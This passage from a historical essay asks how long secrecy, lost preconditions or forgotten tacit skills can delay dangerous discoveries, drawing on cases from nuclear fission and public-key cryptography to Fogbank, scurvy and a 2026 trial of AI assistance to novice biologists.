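Weldon's followers would still have had Mendel's ratios and could still have bred better wheat. A suppressor who feared what people might do with genetics would have gained little from this change of emphasis, just as leaving people with Leibniz's calculus instead of Newton's would not have helped. Contingency would help a suppressor far more if a whole capability could go missing, because people might not look for something they didn't know they lacked.

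### Removing the idea or removing its preconditions

Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of rediscovery each year once its preconditions are in place. If an enforcer erases only the idea, it stays missing for twenty years on average. If the enforcer also erases a precondition with the same 5% chance, people must rediscover the precondition before they can rediscover the idea, which takes forty years on average. The chance that the idea is still missing after twenty years rises from 36% to 74%.

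The advantage shrinks if the precondition is easy to recover. One with a 20% chance of being rediscovered each year adds only five years to the average wait. Substitutes also shorten the wait. If either of two preconditions would be enough, and each has a 5% yearly chance, people will find one of them in about ten years on average instead of twenty. Preconditions with many uses are likely to come back quickly because many people want them. Without microwave engineering there would have been no maser in 1954, but there would also have been no radar, which armies would have paid a great deal to get back.

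Mathematics offers a cleaner example of a precondition worth removing. Whitty reports that around 2003, three independent proofs showed that algebraic structures called Moufang loops have a certain property. Hiding any one proof would not have kept the result from being known. But all three relied on a 70-page classification that Peter Kleidman had published in 1987, so hiding that might have delayed them all. To do so, the enforcer would have had to recognize the classification's importance about sixteen years before the proofs appeared.

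Removing a precondition should therefore delay an idea longer than removing the idea alone, if the precondition is hard to replace and people don't badly want it for something else. An enforcer who already knows the dangerous idea has a reasonable chance of finding such a precondition by working backward from it. One who is trying to prevent ideas that nobody has had yet would have the same difficulty predicting them as Roosevelt's panel did.

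Interest may be the easiest precondition to remove, because people can lose it without losing any tools or knowledge. Townes recalled that in the 1930s science fiction had made rockets so disreputable that Caltech warned its students not to talk about the school's own rocket work. After the war he asked a leading American astrophysicist what to study in radio astronomy, and was told that no one would ever learn anything about astronomy from radio waves. Many American astronomers agreed, and the United States fell behind. The Australians, British and Dutch pursued the subject, and their success brought the Americans back to it.

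## How long have governments kept dangerous discoveries from being made again elsewhere?

American radio astronomy fell behind through neglect, but governments have also kept findings secret deliberately. Some of those secrets have since come out, so it is possible to measure how long they lasted. A fair test needs someone who kept a finding secret, someone elsewhere who reached it without help, and reliable dates for both. The usual problem is ruling out help, because states spy on each other, and a government that hides how a weapon works can seldom hide that it works, so rivals learn that it can be built.

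### Nuclear fission

In December 1938 scientists found that neutrons can split uranium atoms. If each split released more neutrons, those might split more atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues were unenthusiastic. He raised secrecy again in January 1939 with Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!"

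On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning of bombs and promising to cable if the Americans agreed to secrecy. Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie two days later and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Two experiments on different floors of one building at Columbia showed the same thing that month, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*.

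By then German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Fermi had reluctantly agreed to hold the Columbia papers back. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to the journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised their support.

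Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, and he doubted that everyone would keep a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. A misleading American news release had also convinced the French that the secret was already out, but the group it described had seen a different and harmless kind of neutron. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Germany and Britain read it and alerted their governments, which both started official research.

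Weart thinks Szilard's campaign came "within an inch of success". The French and Columbia teams both assumed that laboratories everywhere were racing them, but Weart finds that only these two were doing this kind of experiment. If both had stayed silent, the result might have stayed out of print for a while. It would probably have come out before long, because between June 1939 and February 1940, Szilard, the French team, Werner Heisenberg in Germany and various Soviet groups all worked out the next step, that a reactor could run if they found a suitable material to slow the neutrons down.

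Finding that material was harder. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which made it suitable. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, eventually took Szilard's side. German physicists did their own experiments later that year, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

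Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result could conceivably have changed the course of the war. That may overstate the importance of one measurement, since Germany never put anything like America's resources into the work. Still, the carbon result is the clearest case here of a withheld finding that a capable rival looked for and missed. Many physicists could come up with the idea of a reactor on their own, but the measurement was easy to get wrong, and the Germans had no published figure to check theirs against.

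Scientists could keep such results secret only if they recognized them. In May 1940 Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself undergo fission. On 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, physicists at Berkeley, published an observation of the first step in that process. They had not connected it with fission research. Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a system of censorship. Breit wrote to journal editors, and within weeks a committee of physicists was screening American papers on fission. The government had ordered none of this. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so that the delay would not deprive authors of credit.

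### What the silence gave away

The censorship left a gap in the journals. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck. In 1942, Flerov was a lieutenant in the Red Army when he saw some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical note, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes a Soviet recollection that the lack of any American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery had also helped convince the Soviets that such work was under way.

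How much a silence reveals depends on how else it could have come about. Suppose that Flerov had started out thinking an American bomb project was 20% likely. Suppose also that such a project would empty the journals of nuclear papers with a probability of 90%, and that wartime disruption alone would do so with a probability of 10%. After seeing the gap, Flerov should have put the chance of a project at

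(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If there was a 50% chance that disruption alone would have kept fission papers out of the journals, the answer falls to 31%. The gap was informative because physicists had been publishing so much on fission just before it.

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Soviet scientists had also learned from open papers before the gap in publication appeared. In February 1941, Maslov argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* that recent research, most of it published abroad, showed a chain reaction was possible in one type of uranium.

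Outsiders can infer from this kind of silence that a subject is worth pursuing, but not how to pursue it. To hide even that, a censor has to keep the field looking normal by letting people keep publishing work close to the dangerous part. Breit's committee did pass papers it judged innocuous, but evidently too few to fill the gap.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. Those four years are a poor measure of how long rediscovery takes, because Soviet spies had obtained detailed information from inside the American project and the destruction of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible.

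### Thermonuclear weapons

Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, get much of their energy from joining light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones. Five states had tested them by 1968.

| State | First fission test | First full thermonuclear test | Time after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 3 years |
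| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | almost 15 years |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | almost 16 years |

The Soviet date is debatable because a test in August 1953 had already drawn some of its energy from fusion, though by a more limited method.

The last column is a poor measure of how hard the secret was to rediscover. China took less than three years to go from its first fission test to a thermonuclear one, while France took more than eight. China's figure in the column is high mainly because it started late. The figures also depend on when each government decided that it wanted the weapon and could pay for it.

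Historians and veterans of the programs still dispute how independent the later four were. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union early American ideas about a hydrogen bomb, but he had left Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, years before the Americans found the approach that worked. Soviet physicists said they reached that approach themselves in 1954. Some Americans suspected the Soviets had learned it from the fallout of the 1952 test, but Soviet veterans replied that they had obtained no useful samples. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the war and later studied fallout from other countries' tests. Chinese accounts describe China's work as independent, but outsiders have found this hard to check.

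French participants have said that their laboratory already had the right idea in 1967, among several others, when a British scientist indicated which one to pursue. If so, the hint saved a good deal of time even though it contained almost no technical information.

All four knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, because the American tests had shown that it was. Their cases are therefore better evidence of how long it takes to repeat a known achievement than of how long an unsuspected one would stay hidden.

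### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to measure the value of secrecy by asking a few young physicists to design an atomic bomb from public sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the "Nth country", whichever state might get the bomb next. It began with David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019), the three had little or no experience of nuclear physics.

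The laboratory told the physicists to avoid classified information, so that they wouldn't draw on what it already knew. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a member's facial expression might give something away. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, reports that the group had a complete first design by the end of 1965 and submitted its final one for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. After the physicists briefed the laboratory, a weapons designer told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

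The project took about three person-years of effort. This doesn't measure how long rediscovery would take elsewhere, because the laboratory had told the participants what to look for. They also knew that a bomb could be built, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known during the war. They had two decades of new publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors, and a computer for their calculations. Their report listed possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature, but censors have removed the details.

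The weapons designer, James Frank, placed the three beginners in the top quarter of American physics doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. Still, a government that wanted a bomb could presumably find three people that good.

Nobody built the bomb. The group estimated that a plant to make its nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive considers access to that material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Frank also thought that knowledge of how to make a bomb was much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints, which fits the role of tacit knowledge. By the 1960s, then, the secrecy of the basic design provided only modest protection. The main obstacle was getting the material, and a plant that employs several hundred people is much easier to watch than three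 physicists in a library.

The designers saw no way to produce a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it. The need for a test slows a rival down and exposes the rival's work. Secrets in cryptography, the science of codes, lack this protection because a mathematician can check an idea with pencil and paper.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Armies had difficulty delivering the keys, but cryptographers assumed that sharing them was unavoidable. In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key for decoding it.

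James Ellis worked on protecting government communications at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he read a 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting a telephone call. The person receiving the call would add noise to the line and then subtract it, so an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The scheme was impractical, but it needed no shared key. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether a written code could also work without one, and proved within minutes that it was possible in theory. He put the proof in an internal report in January 1970, but did not know enough number theory to find a practical method.

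Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers together and sends only the product, *N*. To encode a message, which is first turned into a number *M*, the sender calculates

*C* = *Mᴺ*

and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. Decoding *C* requires the two primes, and nobody knew a fast way to recover them from a large enough *N*. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the system now called RSA, in which the sender calculates *C* = *Mᵉ* instead, with a number *e* that the recipient can choose. Cocks's method is RSA with *e* equal to *N*. Few multiples match so closely.

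Ellis's colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to create a shared secret while communicating in public. They agree openly on two numbers, such as 3 and 17. One person secretly picks 5, calculates 3⁵, and sends the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 5. The other secretly picks 7 and sends the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. The first then calculates 11⁵ and the second calculates 5⁷, and both get a remainder of 10 after dividing by 17. With much larger numbers, an eavesdropper who sees everything they send has no known practical way to work out the shared result. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method in November 1976, except that they required the second public number to be prime.

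Diffie and Hellman first suggested public-key cryptography in print in June 1976, more than six years after Ellis's report. RSA followed Cocks's method by about three years and five months. The gap for the shared secret is harder to establish. Williamson wrote it up in August 1976, only three months before Diffie and Hellman published it. The evidence for an earlier date is Ellis's statement that Williamson had thought of it long before.

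Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have discovered public-key cryptography first, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Cryptography Stack Exchange describes a GCHQ paper from December 1977, released by the US National Security Agency (NSA), that supports the sequence of events. This evidence matters because a secret agency's claim to priority deserves some suspicion, and GCHQ made this one public only in December 1997. Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Public-key cryptography is therefore one of the cleanest tests available of how long secrecy can prevent rediscovery. Outsiders closed a lead of three to six years without knowing there was anything to find, and there is no sign of spying or hints.

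### Differential cryptanalysis

In the same decade, an IBM team designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES) kept a code-breaking method secret for much longer. DES is a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. It scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and each round mixes in part of a secret key. The mixing operation, written ⊕, gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ.

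An attacker who follows a single message through the rounds soon gets lost, because the unknown key affects every step. Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages instead. If *a* and *b* are corresponding parts of the two messages and *k* is part of the key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out. Some differences are more likely than others to survive the rest of the scrambling, so an attacker who can get enough chosen pairs of messages encoded will find patterns that reveal the key.

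Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, writes that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, the team published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. The method worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries by revealing it. Because the design was unexplained, many outsiders wrongly suspected that the designers had hidden a weakness in DES.

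Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas that year against a Japanese cipher called FEAL. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir did so soon afterward. The secret therefore lasted 14 to 16 years. Murphy may not have worked wholly independently, since Shamir had demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining how it worked.

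Coppersmith helped design DES and had a reputation to defend, but the cipher itself supports his account. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, found that almost any structural change made DES much weaker. Breaking the full cipher with their attack required encrypting about 140 trillion chosen messages, while a version with eight rounds could be broken on a personal computer in two minutes. An observer quoted by Tech Insider had already inferred in 1990 that the designers knew of the attack, because the form known then was faster than trying every key against 15 rounds but not against the 16 that DES uses.

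This secret lasted more than twice as long as public-key cryptography, perhaps partly because the best-known public cipher had been built to resist the method, so people who studied it had little chance of stumbling on a successful attack. Biham and Shamir credit FEAL, a later and weaker cipher, with motivating the first version of their attack. If that explanation is right, the IBM team protected its secret partly by strengthening the cipher that would otherwise have been the easiest place to discover it.

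### Secret patents in the Second World War

These cases are famous but few. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies secrecy on a much larger scale. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an application secret if publishing it might harm national defense. Anyone who disobeyed faced up to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. In November 1945, it canceled nearly all the orders still in force.

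A secrecy order typically delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years. To see whether the ideas got out anyway, Gross took words that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war and tracked them through other patents and books. Words from secret patents became more common than words from other patents only in 1945, when the orders were ending. Gross concludes that the policy worked. But this test tracks only words, and someone who independently invented the same device might well have called it something else.

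The study provides better evidence of how withholding affects other people's work. Gross compared secret patents filed early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with secret patents filed in 1945, which were hidden for months. Among companies and individuals without government research contracts, the 1945 patents were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years afterward, and then faded. Longer secrecy seems to have prevented a round of follow-on inventions, but later inventors returned to the ideas once they could read about them.

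Secrecy also seems to have driven some inventors away. Firms that had a large share of their patent applications in a field ordered secret were less likely to patent in that field after the war, until at least 1960. They may have kept doing the research and only stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks a real change in research is more likely, because small firms reacted most, and large firms would be better able to rely on trade secrets. In that case the orders not only withheld inventions but also reduced the number of people looking for similar ones, as a ban would.

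### The intervals, and the secrets missing from them

The table lists the cases in which an outsider found, or tried to find, what someone else was withholding. It leaves out the Nth Country Experiment, because the laboratory set the starting date, and the wartime patents, because the government released them.

| Finding | Who held it | Who found it again | Interval | What spoils the comparison |
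|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission releases neutrons | Columbia, March 1939 | Paris, March 1939 | Less than a month | Each team knew that the other was interested |
| Carbon suits a reactor | United States, spring 1940 | Not Germany, which got the wrong answer | Still missed in 1945 | Germany tried only briefly |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years | Espionage, and public use of the bomb |
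| Thermonuclear weapon | United States, 1952 | Four other states, 1955–68 | 3 to 16 years | Espionage, fallout, hints and late starts |
| Idea of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 6 years | Nothing known |
| RSA | GCHQ, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3 years | Diffie and Hellman had published the problem |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, by 1974 | Academic cryptographers, 1988–90 | 14 to 16 years | DES was public |

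As with calculus and natural selection, averaging these intervals would be a mistake, because the record overrepresents ideas that somebody found again. Official secrecy makes this bias worse. Ellis explains that cryptographic agencies normally reveal a secret only once keeping it can bring no further benefit, so they have most reason to keep the secrets that outsiders have never found.

Historians who learn of secrets only when somebody rediscovers them can greatly underestimate how long secrets last. Suppose a government has 100 secrets, each with a 3% chance of rediscovery per year. After twenty years, historians would know of about 46, which would have lasted nine and a half years on average. The true average for all 100 is 33 years.

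The table is also biased in the opposite direction, toward overstating how long secrets lasted, because a government that finds a rival's secret often has the same reasons to hide it. If Soviet cryptographers worked out differential cryptanalysis in 1976 and kept quiet, for example, the American secret lasted only two years, and the table overstates it by more than a decade. The dates for cryptography are dates of public rediscovery, which could be much later than the first one.

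There is a little evidence of secrets that lasted longer. Gross mentions two cryptographic patent applications from the war years that stayed secret until 2000. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that the IBM team had known about, and he refused to say.

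## Can a dangerous technology be forgotten?

GCHQ and IBM never lost the discoveries they withheld, because they kept employing people who understood them. But if everyone stopped practicing a technology, even the institutions that invented it might lose the knowledge, and then nobody would have to guard it.

In a 1995 article reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his colleague Graham Spinardi argued that knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could die with the people who have it. This could happen if much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't put it into words, diagrams or computer files for others to copy. After perhaps two generations without design or production, anyone who wanted the weapons would in a sense have to reinvent them, even with the old documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi were replying to the common claim that nobody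 can uninvent nuclear weapons, which they said treats the knowledge as explicit.

### Copying a laser

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on the work of Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defense laboratory announced the laser in 1970, and by the summer of 1971 seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. One group built what seemed to be an exact copy of another group's laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

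In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained one reason for such failures. The wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. Anyone who had visited a successful laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up near the electrode. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, making the wire too long.

The people who built working lasers could not have written complete instructions, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. Another built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American laboratory built one with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

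Scientists withheld some of what was missing from the articles, so not all of it was tacit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that scientists publish enough to show that they have done something but never enough for anyone else to do it. Once somebody realizes that the wire has to be short, they can tell others in one sentence. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, describes Russian measurements of sapphire that Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat, and suggests that slightly fuller reports would help. The tacit part of a technique can therefore shrink as people work out what they have been doing right, which makes the technique harder to forget.

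### What bomb designers could not write down

During the Second World War, some physicists expected the atomic bomb to be easy to design once they had the nuclear material. For that reason, Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to bother joining Los Alamos. An early plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, largely because the engineering was much harder than the physicists had expected.

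MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still needed experience to judge when to trust the programs. They thought a prediction of an explosion's energy was pretty good if it came within 25% of the measured value. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed. Another said the United States had only about fifty good designers.

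The designers had a motive to stress judgment, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and said that only testing could teach judgment. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that laboratory staff who favored a ban didn't deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs.

Other countries' experience helps to check what the designers said. Even with a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain took five years, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory. They knew what the parts should be like but often not how to make them. American officials said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistan needed several years to master. One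 official reportedly said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq bought a great deal of specialized equipment but still had no bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years, partly because it was short of skilled people and partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981.

These delays reflect more than the time needed to acquire tacit knowledge. Most of these states were also building an industry to produce the nuclear material, with fewer resources than the wartime Americans had. Their first tests all seem to have worked, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to acquire without a teacher. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that even beginners could produce a credible design on paper, so most of the difficulty was probably in making the weapon. The evidence supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that documents are not enough, but it also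 shows that a determined state could acquire the missing know-how within about ten years.

### Fogbank

MacKenzie and Spinardi thought nuclear skills were more likely to be lost by accident than on purpose. Laboratories that only looked after old weapons would lose their experienced staff to retirement, and might not notice how much they had forgotten. Something similar happened during a three-year halt in American testing that began in 1958. Designers came to trust their calculations more, and a later test showed that they had badly underestimated the effects of aging on many weapons.

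The best-known accidental loss involves Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s and, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, decided in 2000 to make it again. By then the agency responsible no longer knew how. It had kept few records, and almost everyone with the expertise had retired or left, according to government auditors quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed*.

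According to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*, engineers had a tentative process by March 2007, but the material had problems in the final tests. The agency then made Fogbank a top priority and later said it had been producing the material successfully since spring 2008. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, puts the cost of dealing with the production problems at $69 million and the delay to the first refurbished warhead at a year.

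The knowledge was easier to recover than the eight years from decision to success suggest. GAO also blames poor management. The new factory opened about a year late, and the agency did not use an existing pilot plant to practice the process, although it had planned to. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that such failures mattered at least as much as the loss of trained people.

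The technical cause was that modern purification removed an impurity the process needed, according to a 2009 Los Alamos article discussed in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*. The original ingredients had contained the impurity, but the original workers had not known that it mattered, so even perfect notes of everything they knew would have left it out.

Keeping this sort of knowledge takes continuous work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its efforts to preserve weapons knowledge and teach it to new staff, more than eighty years after the first bomb.

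### The cure for scurvy

People can also lose the use of written knowledge while they still have the text. Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. An English captain gave his crew lemon juice against scurvy in 1601. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sick sailors, two men to each, and the pair who got oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice routinely in 1795, and scurvy became rare on its ships.

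In the 1860s the Royal Navy switched from lemons to limes from the West Indies. Lime juice contains much less vitamin C than lemon juice, and processing and storage destroyed much of what it had. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages and sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill. Then men on a British Arctic expedition developed scurvy in 1875–76. Many doctors stopped believing that citrus prevented the disease and blamed spoiled meat instead. Robert Scott's men developed scurvy in Antarctica in the early 1900s.

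In 1907 two Norwegian researchers, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, found that guinea pigs get scurvy on a diet of grain. Most animals make their own vitamin C, but guinea pigs and humans do not, so scientists had a quick way to test which foods prevent scurvy. By the end of the First World War, British researchers had used it to show that lime juice was far less effective against scurvy than lemon juice.

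Lind's book was available the whole time. The Navy knew that citrus juice worked but not why, so it had no way to tell that it had replaced the cure with something much weaker. When the new juice failed, it seemed to disprove the old result. For someone who wanted to suppress a technique, spreading a faulty version might work better than burning the instructions, because it would give people a reason to stop believing in the technique. But this works only until somebody has a good test, and guinea pigs, which provided one for scurvy, were easy to get.

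### Skills in small populations

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that a skill can also disappear because too few people practice it. In Henrich's model, everyone in a group of *N* people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few happen to do better, and the best of them becomes the next generation's model. If a typical copy falls short by *α*, and *β* measures how much the copies vary, the best person's skill changes in each generation by an average of

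*β*(ln *N* + 0.577) − *α*

A larger group is more likely to produce an unusually good copy, so it can maintain harder skills. If *β* is 1, an easy skill with an *α* of 4 survives in any group of more than about 31 people, while a hard one with an *α* of 9 needs about 4,550.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 8,000 years ago. Its people, who may have numbered about 4,000 when Europeans arrived, had a much simpler set of tools than mainland Australians. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and caught fish, but their descendants gave up both.

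Critics doubt that population size was the cause. The anthropologist Dwight Read argued that the tools hunter-gatherers make depend more on their environment and the risks they face than on population size, so the Tasmanians may simply have stopped making things they no longer needed. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that the archaeological evidence for an effect of population size is weak, and that the model depends on unrealistic assumptions about whom people copy. Henrich and others defended the model, and the dispute is unresolved.

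A case from Greenland is easier to interpret. In the 1820s an epidemic hit the Polar Inuit, a group of perhaps 200 people, and killed many of the older ones. The survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows, though both would certainly have been useful. The skills stayed lost for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island who still had them arrived and taught the group.

An enforcer could copy these conditions by scattering experts into small groups and preventing contact between them. That would take heavy enforcement, at least until the last experts died. Henrich's model also leaves out writing, so it fits a modern technology only to the extent that the technology depends on tacit knowledge.

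### Why recovery is usually easier

People trying to recover a lost technology know that it once worked, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this limits their argument. They note that the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into an all-out program once the Americans had shown that a bomb was possible. Soviet scientists also did not need to pursue as many approaches at once, because they knew which had succeeded.

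Records and surviving objects help too, though sometimes less than you would expect. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that recovering a tacit skill is not necessarily easier than first acquiring it, since there is nothing complete to copy. But much of the relevant skill may survive in other industries. Nuclear power stations employ people who know how to handle nuclear materials, and ordinary military engineering preserves other useful skills. A cruder weapon might also need less skill than the weapons existing programs chose to build.

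MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore want forgetting combined with control of nuclear materials and with changes that make states less interested in having the weapons. Forgetting would slow any attempt to rebuild them, giving inspectors more time to notice. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, similarly treats lasting disarmament as the "unmaking" of a whole system, including its materials, institutions and skills.

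### Can AI replace a teacher?

If an AI could teach practical skills as well as an experienced colleague, a technology could survive the loss of everyone who had practiced it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use AI, including the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. For eight weeks, everyone worked without a teacher or a written procedure on separate tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

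Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

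Both the AI users and the internet group rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. During the study, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong.

So few people finished that, even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The models also date from the summer of 2025, and much stronger ones are now available. The trial is therefore fair evidence that those models were no substitute for a teacher, but poor evidence about today's models.

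The internet group's results may be more relevant to whether a technology can be forgotten. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells, which people normally learn from someone in the laboratory. Yet more than half of these beginners succeeded without AI or a teacher. Video can apparently preserve some skills of the kind that Collins's laser builders had to learn by visiting one another.

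### What fades without enforcement

Skill at making physical things fades fastest. Nearly all the ability to make Fogbank was lost less than twenty years after routine production, though nobody was trying to suppress it. A technology is most likely to be forgotten if it needs many specialists working together, has few written records and has no other use. An enforcer would still have to stop people from practicing it and training successors for a generation or more. After that, the enforcer could relax somewhat, because so much skill would be lost that anyone starting again would need years of visible trial and error.

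An enforcer gets no such help with a theorem or an algorithm. Collins argued that even algebra depends on tacit rules, such as knowing that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in print. But schools teach those rules to almost everyone for other reasons, so they won't disappear along with one dangerous result. A proof also remains usable when people lose interest in the theorem, as they did with Jordan's for more than a century. If every copy of Clifford Cocks's report on encryption but one had vanished in 1973, a programmer who found the last one today could implement the method the same day.

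Computer programs are even easier to use after a long gap, because the person running one doesn't have to understand it. An old program may need an old machine, but a competent programmer can usually imitate the machine in software or rewrite the program.

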